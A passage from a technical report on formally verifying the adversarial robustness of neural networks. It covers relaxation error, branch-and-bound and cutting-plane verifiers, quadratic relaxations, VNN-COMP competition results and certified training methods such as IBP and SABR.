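The error an unstable neuron can add depends on its range. The upper side of the triangle is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, the gap is 1. For l = −0.1 and u = 3.9, the range is equally wide, but the gap is only about 0.1 because the neuron is on over almost all of that range.

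These errors add up. Suppose we take 50 copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs, and subtract all 100 neuron outputs from c. The true worst margin is c − 100, while the linear program gives c − 150. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable and the triangles taller, which helps explain why certified accuracy falls so quickly.

Ignoring which values neurons can take together can cause errors on many images, as the wide adversarially trained network shows. This network has only one hidden layer, so its pre-activation bounds are exact, and so is the joint relaxation of a whole layer that Mao and colleagues studied. All of the linear program's error on this network, which affected at least 2,933 images, therefore comes from relaxing its 500 neurons separately.

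Errors compound with depth because a loose bound in an early layer gives later neurons ranges that are too wide. For example, we can add a third neuron, with input z3 = h1 + h2 − 2, to the two-neuron network and let the margin be c − ReLU(z3). In the square, h1 + h2 is never more than 2, so the new neuron is always off and the margin is always c. But the linear program's upper bound on h1 + h2 is 3, so it gives z3 a range of −2 to 1 and treats the neuron as unstable. Its lower bound on the margin is then c − 1.

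With c = 0.5, the linear program therefore can't certify a network whose output never changes. If the last weight were 10 instead of 1, the bound would be c − 10. In the table above, the ratio grows as depth increases from two to nine layers, which fits this explanation, but the deeper networks also have more neurons that could be unstable.

### Could another network compute the same function more cleanly?

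Many different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. Two theoretical papers show that some functions have no network for which a simple relaxation is exact.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class, and 0 belongs to the positive class. The network

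f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x|, and classifies all three points correctly at every radius below 1. Around 0, with radius r, its lowest output is 1 − r. Interval propagation lets both ReLUs equal r at once and gives 1 − 2r, so it proves robustness only for r below 1/2.

Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network lets interval propagation certify all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to be negative between −3 and −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative again between 1 and 3. Its output is continuous, so it must be zero at both −1 and 1. They also show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the bounds from interval propagation contain that output for some smaller interval strictly between them. Here that output is zero, so interval propagation fails to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

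This theorem is narrower than it may seem. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved in 2020 that for any continuous function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function closely enough that its interval bounds are within that error of the true range. Interval bounds could therefore certify a suitable network at the three points up to a radius of 0.99. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies the corresponding question for networks that run in the finite-precision arithmetic computers use.

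The limit is much stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. They prove that, for any α up to 1, intervals can't certify such a network at radius α if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. At α = 0.5, that is nine points. One hidden layer can classify any number of such points robustly if the robustness doesn't have to be provable with intervals.

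The triangle relaxation does better with a single input. For 1 − |x|, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + r)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (r − x)/2. These add up to r, so the lower bound is exactly 1 − r. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) show in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that every convex function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces has a network that the triangle relaxation analyses exactly. The same holds for concave functions, such as 1 − |x|.

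The triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound even the maximum of two inputs. We can compute max(x, y) with a single neuron as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper side is (x − y + 1)/2. This gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids this error on every box of inputs. Their proof uses a region around a point where x = y, small enough that every neuron either never switches inside it or switches exactly on the line x = y. Within that region, they can replace the whole network, whatever its depth, with a linear function plus one neuron without loosening the relaxation. That simpler network is the one we just calculated, up to scale, and its bound is not exact.

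The result is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at a box's lowest and highest corners gives its exact range. Like the theorem for intervals, this one rules out exact bounds but not very close ones, so neither can be used to predict how loose a bound will be on a particular trained network. The theorems show that redesigning the network can't always remove the error completely. The experiments show that the error is large for ordinary networks.

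### Current verifiers

The 2019 figures no longer describe the best available methods. Chiu and colleagues tested recent verifiers on small convolutional networks, some of them from the 2019 study, with standard or adversarial training. In the table, β-CROWN adds case splitting to α-CROWN, and the last column shows results for Chiu and colleagues' method with the same kind of splitting. All figures are percentages of the test images.

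| Data and training | ℓ2 radius | PGD found no error | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by β-CROWN | Certified by the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 29.5 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 24 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 49 |

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, α-CROWN certified none of the images, although at least 96.5% of them were robust. The newer method averaged 7 to 49 seconds per image across these four networks, with a limit of 150 seconds, and left 2% to 14.5% of the images undecided.

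These tests use ℓ2 balls, so we can't compare the percentages with the 2019 results for ℓ∞ balls. The radii are also small. A radius of 8/255 allows a change of only eight grey levels if only one pixel value changes. Even at that radius, the best verifier left 14% of the CIFAR-10 images undecided for the network with standard training.

Results can look much better at small perturbations, where *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports 94% certification for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. A high rate at a small ε is weak evidence about the rate at a larger ε, because the bounds approach the network's actual output as ε shrinks towards zero. In the 2019 tests, the linear program certified 90% of images for an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.03, but only 38% for a network of the same shape trained and tested at ε = 0.1. Current verifiers still cannot certify some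 adversarially trained networks, including the teacher networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which a later section discusses.

### How to read a failed certificate

An image that a relaxation fails to certify may still be robust, in which case Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call it a false negative. False negatives were common on the networks in this section. Among the images that exact search could settle, they far outnumbered the errors that PGD had missed. We can't assume the same proportions for the images that no method settled, since those may be closest to the decision boundary.

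Counting undecided images as broken can also distort comparisons between networks. At ε = 0.1, the linear program certified 38% of the images for the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers and 83% for the network with certified training, a difference of 44 points. Exact search showed that the first network's true robust accuracy is between 65.6% and 83.8% and the second's is 85.6%, so the second is more robust by between 2 and 20 points. The rest of the 44-point difference arises because the second network is easier to certify.

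## Tightening a bound that is too loose

When PGD finds no error and α-CROWN gives no certificate, the next step is a method that the convex relaxation barrier does not limit. Splitting the problem into cases is usually the first to try, because the leading tools do it automatically. If there are too many cases, constraints that link several neurons can reduce their number. For ℓ2 balls, relaxations with quadratic terms often work better than either method.

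### Splitting unstable neurons

Branch-and-bound splits the problem at an unstable neuron. In one case the neuron's input z is at least zero and its output is z. In the other, z is at most zero and the output is 0. Neither case needs a triangle for that neuron. The verifier computes a lower bound for each case, sets aside the cases with a positive bound, and splits the others again. The cases together cover the whole perturbation set, so once every case has a positive bound, the verifier has certified the input.

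Take the two-neuron network with c = 2.5. Its linear bound is c − 3 = −0.5, but its true worst margin is 0.5. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases:

- **First neuron off.** Here h1 = 0, and the upper line for the second neuron gives m ≥ c − 1 − (x1 − x2)/2. The minimum over the square is c − 2 = 0.5, so this case is finished.
- **First neuron on.** Here h1 = x1 + x2, which gives m ≥ c − 1 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. The minimum is c − 3 = −0.5, at (1, 1), so this case remains open.

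We then split the second neuron within the open case:

- **Both neurons on.** The margin is exactly c − 2·x1, which is at least c − 2.
- **First on, second off.** The margin is c − x1 − x2, which is also at least c − 2.

All three cases now have a bound of c − 2 = 0.5, so the network is robust. The same three cases certify every network with c above 2. Checking every on-off pattern took four cases in the first section, but here a single relaxation certified both patterns in which the first neuron is off. In a large network, one relaxation can certify an enormous number of patterns.

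Branch-and-bound is also complete for ReLU networks, because every case is linear once all the unstable neurons have been split. With c = 1.8, for example, the case with both neurons on has a minimum of −0.2 at (1, 0), so (1, 0) is an adversarial example.

### Carrying the splits through bound propagation

A linear program can include a condition such as z1 ≥ 0 as one more constraint, but solving a separate program for every case is slow. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to bound propagation with a multiplier β ≥ 0, as in the dual view. If a neuron is on, z is at least zero, so subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it, and a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin in that case. If the neuron is off, the method adds βz instead. This changes only the coefficient of z at the split neuron in the backward pass, so it takes almost no extra time.

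The three cases above needed no multipliers, because their bounds were already exact over the whole square. The margin c + h1 − h2 shows what β can do. When the first neuron is on, the upper line for the second gives

m ≥ c − 1 + ½·x1 + 1.5·x2.

The minimum over the square is c − 3, at (−1, −1). That point does not belong to this case, since z1 = −2 there. Subtracting β(x1 + x2) gives

m ≥ c − 1 + (½ − β)x1 + (1.5 − β)x2,

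and any β from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the minimum to c − 2, which is exact.

The verifier searches for β and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Chiu and colleagues start each new case from the multipliers of the case it came from, so a few steps are enough. The calculation is the same for every case, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

### How many cases, and which neuron to split

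With k unstable neurons, branch-and-bound may need 2ᵏ cases. This number can grow quickly for the previous section's network with 50 copies of the example. Its true worst margin is c − 100, but its linear bound is c − 150. Closing the gap for one copy takes three cases and raises the bound by 1.

At c = 140.5 the linear bound is −9.5, so the search has to close the gap for ten copies, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. At c = 130.5 it has to close the gap for twenty, which takes about 3.5 billion cases. Yet the network is comfortably robust in both examples, with true worst margins of 40.5 and 30.5. Branch-and-bound therefore suits inputs whose first bound is only slightly below zero, or networks with few unstable neurons.

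The choice of neuron matters because a useless split doubles the number of cases to check. Suppose the two-neuron network had ten more unstable neurons with almost no influence on the margin. A search that split those first would need 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 cases instead of three. A simple way to rank neurons is to multiply each neuron's coefficient in the backward pass by the largest gap between its upper line and the ReLU, u|l|/(u − l). The product estimates how much the neuron's relaxation can lower the bound.

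Looking ahead by one split is not always enough. In the example, the worst bound stays at c − 3 after the first split, whichever neuron we choose, and improves only after the second. A rule based on immediate improvement would therefore give no reason to split either neuron.

Verifiers can also reuse results from finished cases, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes two ways of doing this. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of splits can't contain a violation, it records the combination and skips later cases that include it. The Clip-and-Verify step, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, removes parts of a case that can't contain a violation and tightens the ranges of the hidden neurons. Its developers report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on networks used to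 prove that a controller is stable.

### Splitting the inputs instead

If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. In the example with c = 2.5, we need to show that h1 + h2 stays below 2.5. Cutting the range of x1 in half gives linear upper bounds of 1.33 on the left half of the square and 2.67 on the right half. The right half's bound is still above 2.5, but cutting that half again gives 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough to certify the network.

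Narrower input ranges tighten the bounds on every neuron at once, and this works with any activation function. But the bound only approaches the exact value of 2 as the boxes shrink, so values of c closer to 2 need more boxes. The three neuron cases above are enough for all these values of c. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for the five-input aircraft networks from the first section and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

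### One constraint on several neurons

The section on relaxation gave a joint constraint that makes the bound exact for the two-neuron network. In terms of the inputs, it is

**h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1.**

We can check this constraint case by case. With both neurons on, the left side is 2·x1, which is at most 1 + x1 because x1 ≤ 1. With one on, it is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and neither exceeds 1 + x1. With both off, it is 0. With this constraint, the network with c = 2.5 needs no splits. In the network with 50 copies, 50 of these constraints replace up to 3⁵⁰ cases.

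Finding the right constraints is harder in a large network. A network with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million groups of three. PRIMA, a method from 2022, computes approximate joint constraints for many small groups of neurons, but this takes much longer than bounding each neuron separately.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only a few neurons. They select these neurons using existing rules for choosing splits, which are designed to identify the neurons whose separate relaxations lose the most precision. Their method bounds every neuron separately, adds joint constraints on the selected ones, uses these constraints to tighten the ranges, and repeats. They prove that the final ranges are never looser than those from the separate bounds.

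They added this to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. The combination solved 49% more queries than Marabou alone and took 17% less time. They compared it with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so we can't infer from these results how it would compare with α,β-CROWN.

### Adding constraints only where they are needed

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do not have to choose groups, because each of their constraints links one neuron to its own inputs. A neuron with 20 inputs can have more than a million of these constraints, so they add only those that the current solution violates. In the example, the linear program with triangles alone has its solution at (1, 0), with h1 = h2 = 1.5. This violates h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which limit h1 and h2 to 1 at this point. Adding these two constraints and solving again gives the exact bound. They can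 find the most violated constraint for a neuron by sorting its inputs by how far each lies along its range and going through them in order.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that the triangle's upper bound on a neuron's output can exceed the exact one by an amount proportional to the neuron's number of inputs. They also built a fast method that uses bound propagation instead of a linear program, and it certified more images on their test networks than the full triangle program did.

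Constraints added in this way are called cutting planes. Two extensions of β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, include them in bound propagation through multipliers, as β-CROWN does with splits. With a multiplier of 1 on the joint constraint in the example, h1 and h2 cancel and leave c − 1 − x1. GCP-CROWN takes its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, while BICCOS derives them from cases that branch-and-bound has already finished. For instance, if no violation can have both neurons 3 and 8 on, then s₃ + s₈ ≤ 1 is valid in every other case, where sᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off.

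Cutting planes of this kind have helped little with ℓ2 balls. Chiu and colleagues tested five networks without Lipschitz regularisation, and on each one BICCOS certified one percentage point more of the images than β-CROWN did. They left out GCP-CROWN because its solver can't produce suitable constraints for ℓ2 perturbations.

### Relaxations with quadratic terms

A semidefinite relaxation can link all the neurons in a layer without a list of groups. It uses the fact that every ReLU satisfies h(h − z) = 0, which we can rewrite as

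(h − z/2)² = z²/4.

For the two neurons in the example, adding these equations gives

(h1 − z1/2)² + (h2 − z2/2)² = (z1² + z2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2.

On the square, the right-hand side is at most 1, so the pair (h1 − z1/2, h2 − z2/2) lies in a disc of radius 1, where the two coordinates add up to at most √2. Since z1/2 + z2/2 = x1, we get h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This is the semidefinite bound from the section on relaxation.

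For larger networks, the semidefinite method puts the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs into a vector v and works with vvᵀ, the matrix of their pairwise products. This matrix has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. Dropping the rank condition makes the problem convex, but the matrix is large, with about 1.65 million entries for a network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons. Chiu and colleagues describe semidefinite verifiers as prohibitively slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

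Keeping only some of the products reduces the computation. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, start from the triangles and select at most 32 products per hidden layer in their standard setting. For each selected product x·h, they introduce variables for x·h, x² and h², and require the square of the first to be at most the product of the other two. This second-order cone constraint takes far less computation than a condition on the whole matrix.

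On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at ε = 0.1, the linear program certified 12% of the images, the cone relaxation 52% and the semidefinite relaxation 86%. The PGD attack found no error on 90%. The cone relaxation took about 19 seconds per image and the semidefinite relaxation about five and a half hours. Training had included a semidefinite bound in the loss, which probably favours the semidefinite relaxation.

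Most rival classes don't need the slowest method. For each class, Maleki and colleagues ran the linear program first, then the cone relaxation, and the semidefinite relaxation only if both failed. This certified the same 86% in 71 minutes per image, or 45 minutes with a faster semidefinite stage.

The cone relaxation can also be an alternative to branch-and-bound when memory is short. On most of the certifiably trained convolutional networks in the study, the share of images it certified was within three percentage points of α,β-CROWN's. But when Maleki and colleagues raised ε from the training value of 0.1 to 0.15 on two MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory as its list of open cases grew. The cone relaxation finished and certified 7% to 8% of the images, while 32% to 34% withstood PGD. The graphics card had only 12 GB of memory, so α,β-CROWN might have finished on one with more.

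### Why ℓ2 balls need quadratic terms

Suppose the two inputs of the example lie in a disc of radius 1 (an ℓ2 ball) instead of the square. The largest true value of h1 + h2 is still 2, at (1, 0). Each pre-activation now ranges from −√2 to √2, so the triangles give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2, which is at most about 2.41.

The quadratic equation gives an exact bound. Its right-hand side, (x1² + x2²)/2, is at most ½ on the disc, so the sum of h1 − z1/2 and h2 − z2/2 is at most 1. Therefore h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

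| Perturbation set | True maximum of h1 + h2 | Triangles | Quadratic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (ℓ∞) | 2 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Disc (ℓ2) | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |

The advantage grows with dimension. Suppose the pre-activations of n neurons fill a ball of radius r around zero. The upper lines add r/2 for each neuron, or nr/2 in total, which would be necessary only if every |z| could equal r at once. In the ball, the sum of the |z| is at most r√n, so adding r√n/2 is enough. This is smaller by a factor of √n, which is also how many times farther the corners of the surrounding box are from zero than the ball's surface is.

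SDP-CROWN (2025) brings this kind of bound into bound propagation without solving a semidefinite program. It encloses the neurons' possible values in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which is much too wide when two neurons receive nearly the same weighted sum, because the true set of values is then thin and tilted.

The 2026 method from Chiu and colleagues, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape. Its bound is valid only if one of its multipliers is at least as large as every eigenvalue of a matrix built from WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Enforcing this exactly at every step would be too slow, so the method adds up the diagonal entry and the absolute values of the other entries in each row. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest of these sums. In the example, WᵀW is twice the identity matrix, so the sums equal the eigenvalues and the shortcut is exact. The shortcut also suits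 convolutional layers, because an entry of WᵀW is zero unless some convolution window contains both of the corresponding inputs.

The table gives the percentage of images certified on the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. The first four networks appeared in the previous section.

| Data and training | ℓ2 radius | PGD found no error | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splits |
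|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.15 | 98 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 75.5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (second network) | 32/255 | 53 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

Even without splits, the affine-image method certified more images than BICCOS did with splits and cutting planes. It averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image, while BICCOS took more than 100. Splitting added another 4.5 to 17.5 points. For ℓ2 balls, it is therefore better to change the relaxation before splitting.

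### How the verifiers compare

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs different verifiers on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Every tool runs on rented machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided problem earns nothing. The best tool on each set of problems gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional score, so the maximum total across the 16 regular sets in 2025 was 1,600.

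| Tool (2025) | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | Linear bounds with branch-and-bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | Clause learning with linear bounds |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | Zonotopes with branch-and-bound |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | Zonotopes with splits of inputs and neurons |

A zonotope is a set formed by adding line segments to a centre point, so it can track linear dependencies between neurons. The top three tools found similar numbers of counterexamples but differed much more in how many properties they proved. The organisers observed that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors.

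α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems. Of the 124 it left open, 123 came from three sets of image classifiers. Most of its missing points also came from one of these sets, where another tool's wrong answers had gone unpenalised. When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences in counterexamples, its score rose to the full 1,600.

α,β-CROWN also won in July 2026, against twelve other tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Second place went to a new tool, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines methods from this report, including slope optimisation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

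The 2026 entries also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It came ninth, ahead of four others. Its developer wanted to show how many problems a non-expert could solve with basic methods, and which problem sets have become too easy to reveal differences between the leading tools.

### Network sizes and perturbations within reach

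The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN from the 2025 competition.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 |
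| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 |

In 2017, Reluplex took up to four hours for a single robustness proof on networks from the same family as the aircraft networks. Three of the 2025 tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of just under two minutes per problem.

VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved every one of its problems. Some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change, which can leave most neurons stable, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The ResNets are easier to verify than their size suggests because their training included a CROWN bound. But the organisers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, so the solved share would be higher on an unfiltered test set.

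For ℓ∞ balls, the values of ε that verifiers can handle depend heavily on how the network was trained. Maleki and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network with about 166,000 parameters after four kinds of certified training. At ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN certified between 48% and 83% of the images. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 417,000 parameters, it certified between 28% and 40% at ε = 2/255. On both datasets, the certified share was usually within a few points of the accuracy under PGD, so a tighter verifier could have certified few additional images.

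### Transformers and sequence models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Unlike ReLUs, these operations have no on and off states to split, so α,β-CROWN divides the range of a nonlinear function's input and draws new bounding lines on each part.

In the 2025 competition, it certified 125 of 200 images for two vision transformers at ε = 1/255, compared with 83 for PyRAT and 67 for NeuralSAT. The test left out images that PGD could break or that a basic CROWN-style method could certify easily. The transformers had two or three layers and three attention heads, and a billion-parameter transformer would be more than 10,000 times larger. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to verify.

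In the competition's language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier checks only a small classifier, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, that reads this vector. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems. Each certificate covers every vector in a box that contains the vectors of a list of reworded sentences, but the vectors of other rewordings may fall outside it.

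*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies whether bounds stay useful as the sequence grows in Mamba and similar models, which read one token at a time. Each token updates a stored value h to a·h + u, where a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a is fixed at 0.9 and a perturbation can change u by at most 0.01 at every step. If the interval around h has radius r, the next one has radius 0.9r + 0.01. Starting from zero, the radius never exceeds 0.1, however many tokens the model reads.

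In the real models, *a* can also depend on the perturbed input, but a similar formula gives the limit. Xie and Alanwar use it to certify a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, where each copy can be perturbed differently. The computation time doesn't depend on the number of copies.

This works because a is never negative, so repeating the update does not itself loosen the bound. Intervals can become far too wide when the update rotates the stored values. In one of the paper's examples, each step shrinks the true state to about 85% of its length but multiplies the interval radius by about 1.2, so the radius becomes thousands of times larger within 50 steps. In the paper's trained LSTM and GRU networks, which are older designs, the intervals became too wide to be useful after a few dozen tokens.

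The certificates have so far worked best on small models trained for them. On one classification task, models based on minGRU, a simplified GRU, kept more than 80% clean accuracy in every training run. Their certified accuracy with repeated contexts was within a few percentage points of their certified accuracy on the document alone. Mamba, trained with the same objective, fell below 78% clean accuracy in two of three runs.

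## Training a network so that it can be certified

Even a good verifier leaves many images undecided if the network was trained without regard to certification. Certified training includes a bound on the worst-case margin in the loss, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the network robust and the bound tight.

### Losses below and above the worst case

Training for robustness looks for the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss over the training images:

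**min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over x′ in S(x) ].**

The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), where m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins over the other classes. It falls as the margins grow.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so practical methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by PGD, which can't exceed the true maximum. Certified training puts lower bounds on the margins into the formula, which gives a loss at least as high as the true maximum. The two-neuron network with c = 2.5 shows the difference:

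| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that stops at (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Linear bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The certified loss can therefore be high even for a robust network, as it is here.

### From the dual bound to intervals

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on the dual bound described earlier. This bound takes one backward pass to compute and is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can train the weights. On MNIST, one of their networks had a certified error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

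Computing l and u for every hidden neuron takes the most computation. Gowal and colleagues timed the training of a small MNIST network on one graphics card. One pass through the training set took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

Their IBP loss has two parts:

**κ · L(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case logits).**

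The worst-case logits take the interval lower bound for the correct class and the interval upper bound for every other class. Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1, which is standard training, and gradually reduce it, usually to ½, so that the network learns to classify clean images before the worst-case loss receives half the weight.

Training adapted the networks to the loose interval bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a certified error of 8.21%, and an exact solver reduced this only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the solver helped more, reducing the certified error from 55.88% to 49.98%.

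### Why ε starts at zero

Interval bounds are extremely loose on an untrained network. Suppose each neuron has 500 inputs and the starting weights are random with variance 2/500, a common choice. If every input has an interval of radius r, the weighted sum has an interval of radius about 25r. A ReLU then halves that radius if its input interval is centred on zero. Four such layers multiply the radius by about 25,000, so an ε of 8/255 becomes almost 800.

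With bounds this wide, the loss depends mainly on the size of the weights and hardly on the images. Shrinking all the weights would reduce the loss quickly but make the logits nearly the same for every image. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, which they found necessary. On MNIST, they also got better results by training with a larger ε than they tested, such as 0.4 for a test at 0.3.

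*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* used a typical schedule for CIFAR-10, with 10 passes through the data of normal training, then 120 more in which ε rose in equal steps. The loss can rise even while the network is improving, because the task gets harder as ε grows.

Smaller starting weights can keep the intervals at a constant width from layer to layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that a specialised initialisation of this kind, together with batch normalisation and extra regularisation, shortened the training schedule, which had originally taken hundreds of passes. But smaller weights don't make the intervals more accurate, because halving a layer's weights halves both the interval and the true range of the layer's outputs, so the interval is still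 too wide by the same factor.

### Combining linear bounds with intervals

CROWN-IBP is a compromise between intervals and linear bounds. It uses intervals to find the lower and upper bounds l and u for the hidden neurons, then runs CROWN's backward pass only for the final margins, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

The usual version of this method starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually replaces it with the plain interval bound. Halfway through, the loss uses the average of the two. On the two-neuron network, the bounds are c − 3 and c − 4, so their average is c − 3.5. This is a valid lower bound because the average of two lower bounds can't exceed the true minimum.

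Whether switching from the CROWN-IBP bound to intervals helps depends on ε. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, switching gave a certified accuracy of 33.1% at ε = 8/255, compared with 26.7% for keeping the CROWN-IBP bound. At ε = 2/255, switching gave 47.7% and keeping the bound gave 53.8%. The figures for switching come from the method's original paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gaps.

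### Mixing bounds with attacks

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) often severely reduces clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks to get a loss between the attack loss and the full interval loss.

**SABR** runs PGD and then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point PGD finds. The box's radius is a fraction λ of ε. At λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is IBP. In the two-neuron network, suppose λ = 0.2 and the attack finds (1, 0). The box has to stay inside the square, so its centre is at (0.8, 0). Both pre-activations then lie between 0.4 and 1.2, so the margin on the box is at least c − 2.4. The interval bound over the whole square is c − 4, and the true minimum there is c − 2.

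**TAPS** uses intervals for the first layers, then runs an attack on the remaining layers within the resulting box. The intervals can overestimate the worst case, while the attack can underestimate it.

**MTL-IBP** computes both losses separately and adds them with a weight α:

**α · interval loss + (1 − α) · attack loss.**

With α = 0.1 and the values in the table above, this gives 0.1 × 1.70 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.35.

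The true worst-case loss in that example is 0.47, so the MTL-IBP loss is not an upper bound. SABR can also miss the worst case. With c = 1.5, PGD fails if it starts at the centre of the square. A box of radius 0.2 around that point gives a margin of at least 0.7, but the true worst margin is −0.5.

This doesn't make the certificates unsound. After training, a separate verifier computes bounds for the finished weights over the whole perturbation set, without using the training loss. If the loss was misleadingly low, the network may be less robust than it looked during training, and the verifier will certify fewer images. In the example with c = 1.5, no sound verifier could certify the network.

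These methods depend more on a strong verifier, because their intervals may remain loose after training. Kaulen and colleagues describe branch-and-bound verifiers as the usual way to measure certified accuracy for networks trained this way. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* further refines the attack part of the loss by adding distillation, in which the network learns from another network's outputs.

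### What certified training does to the weights

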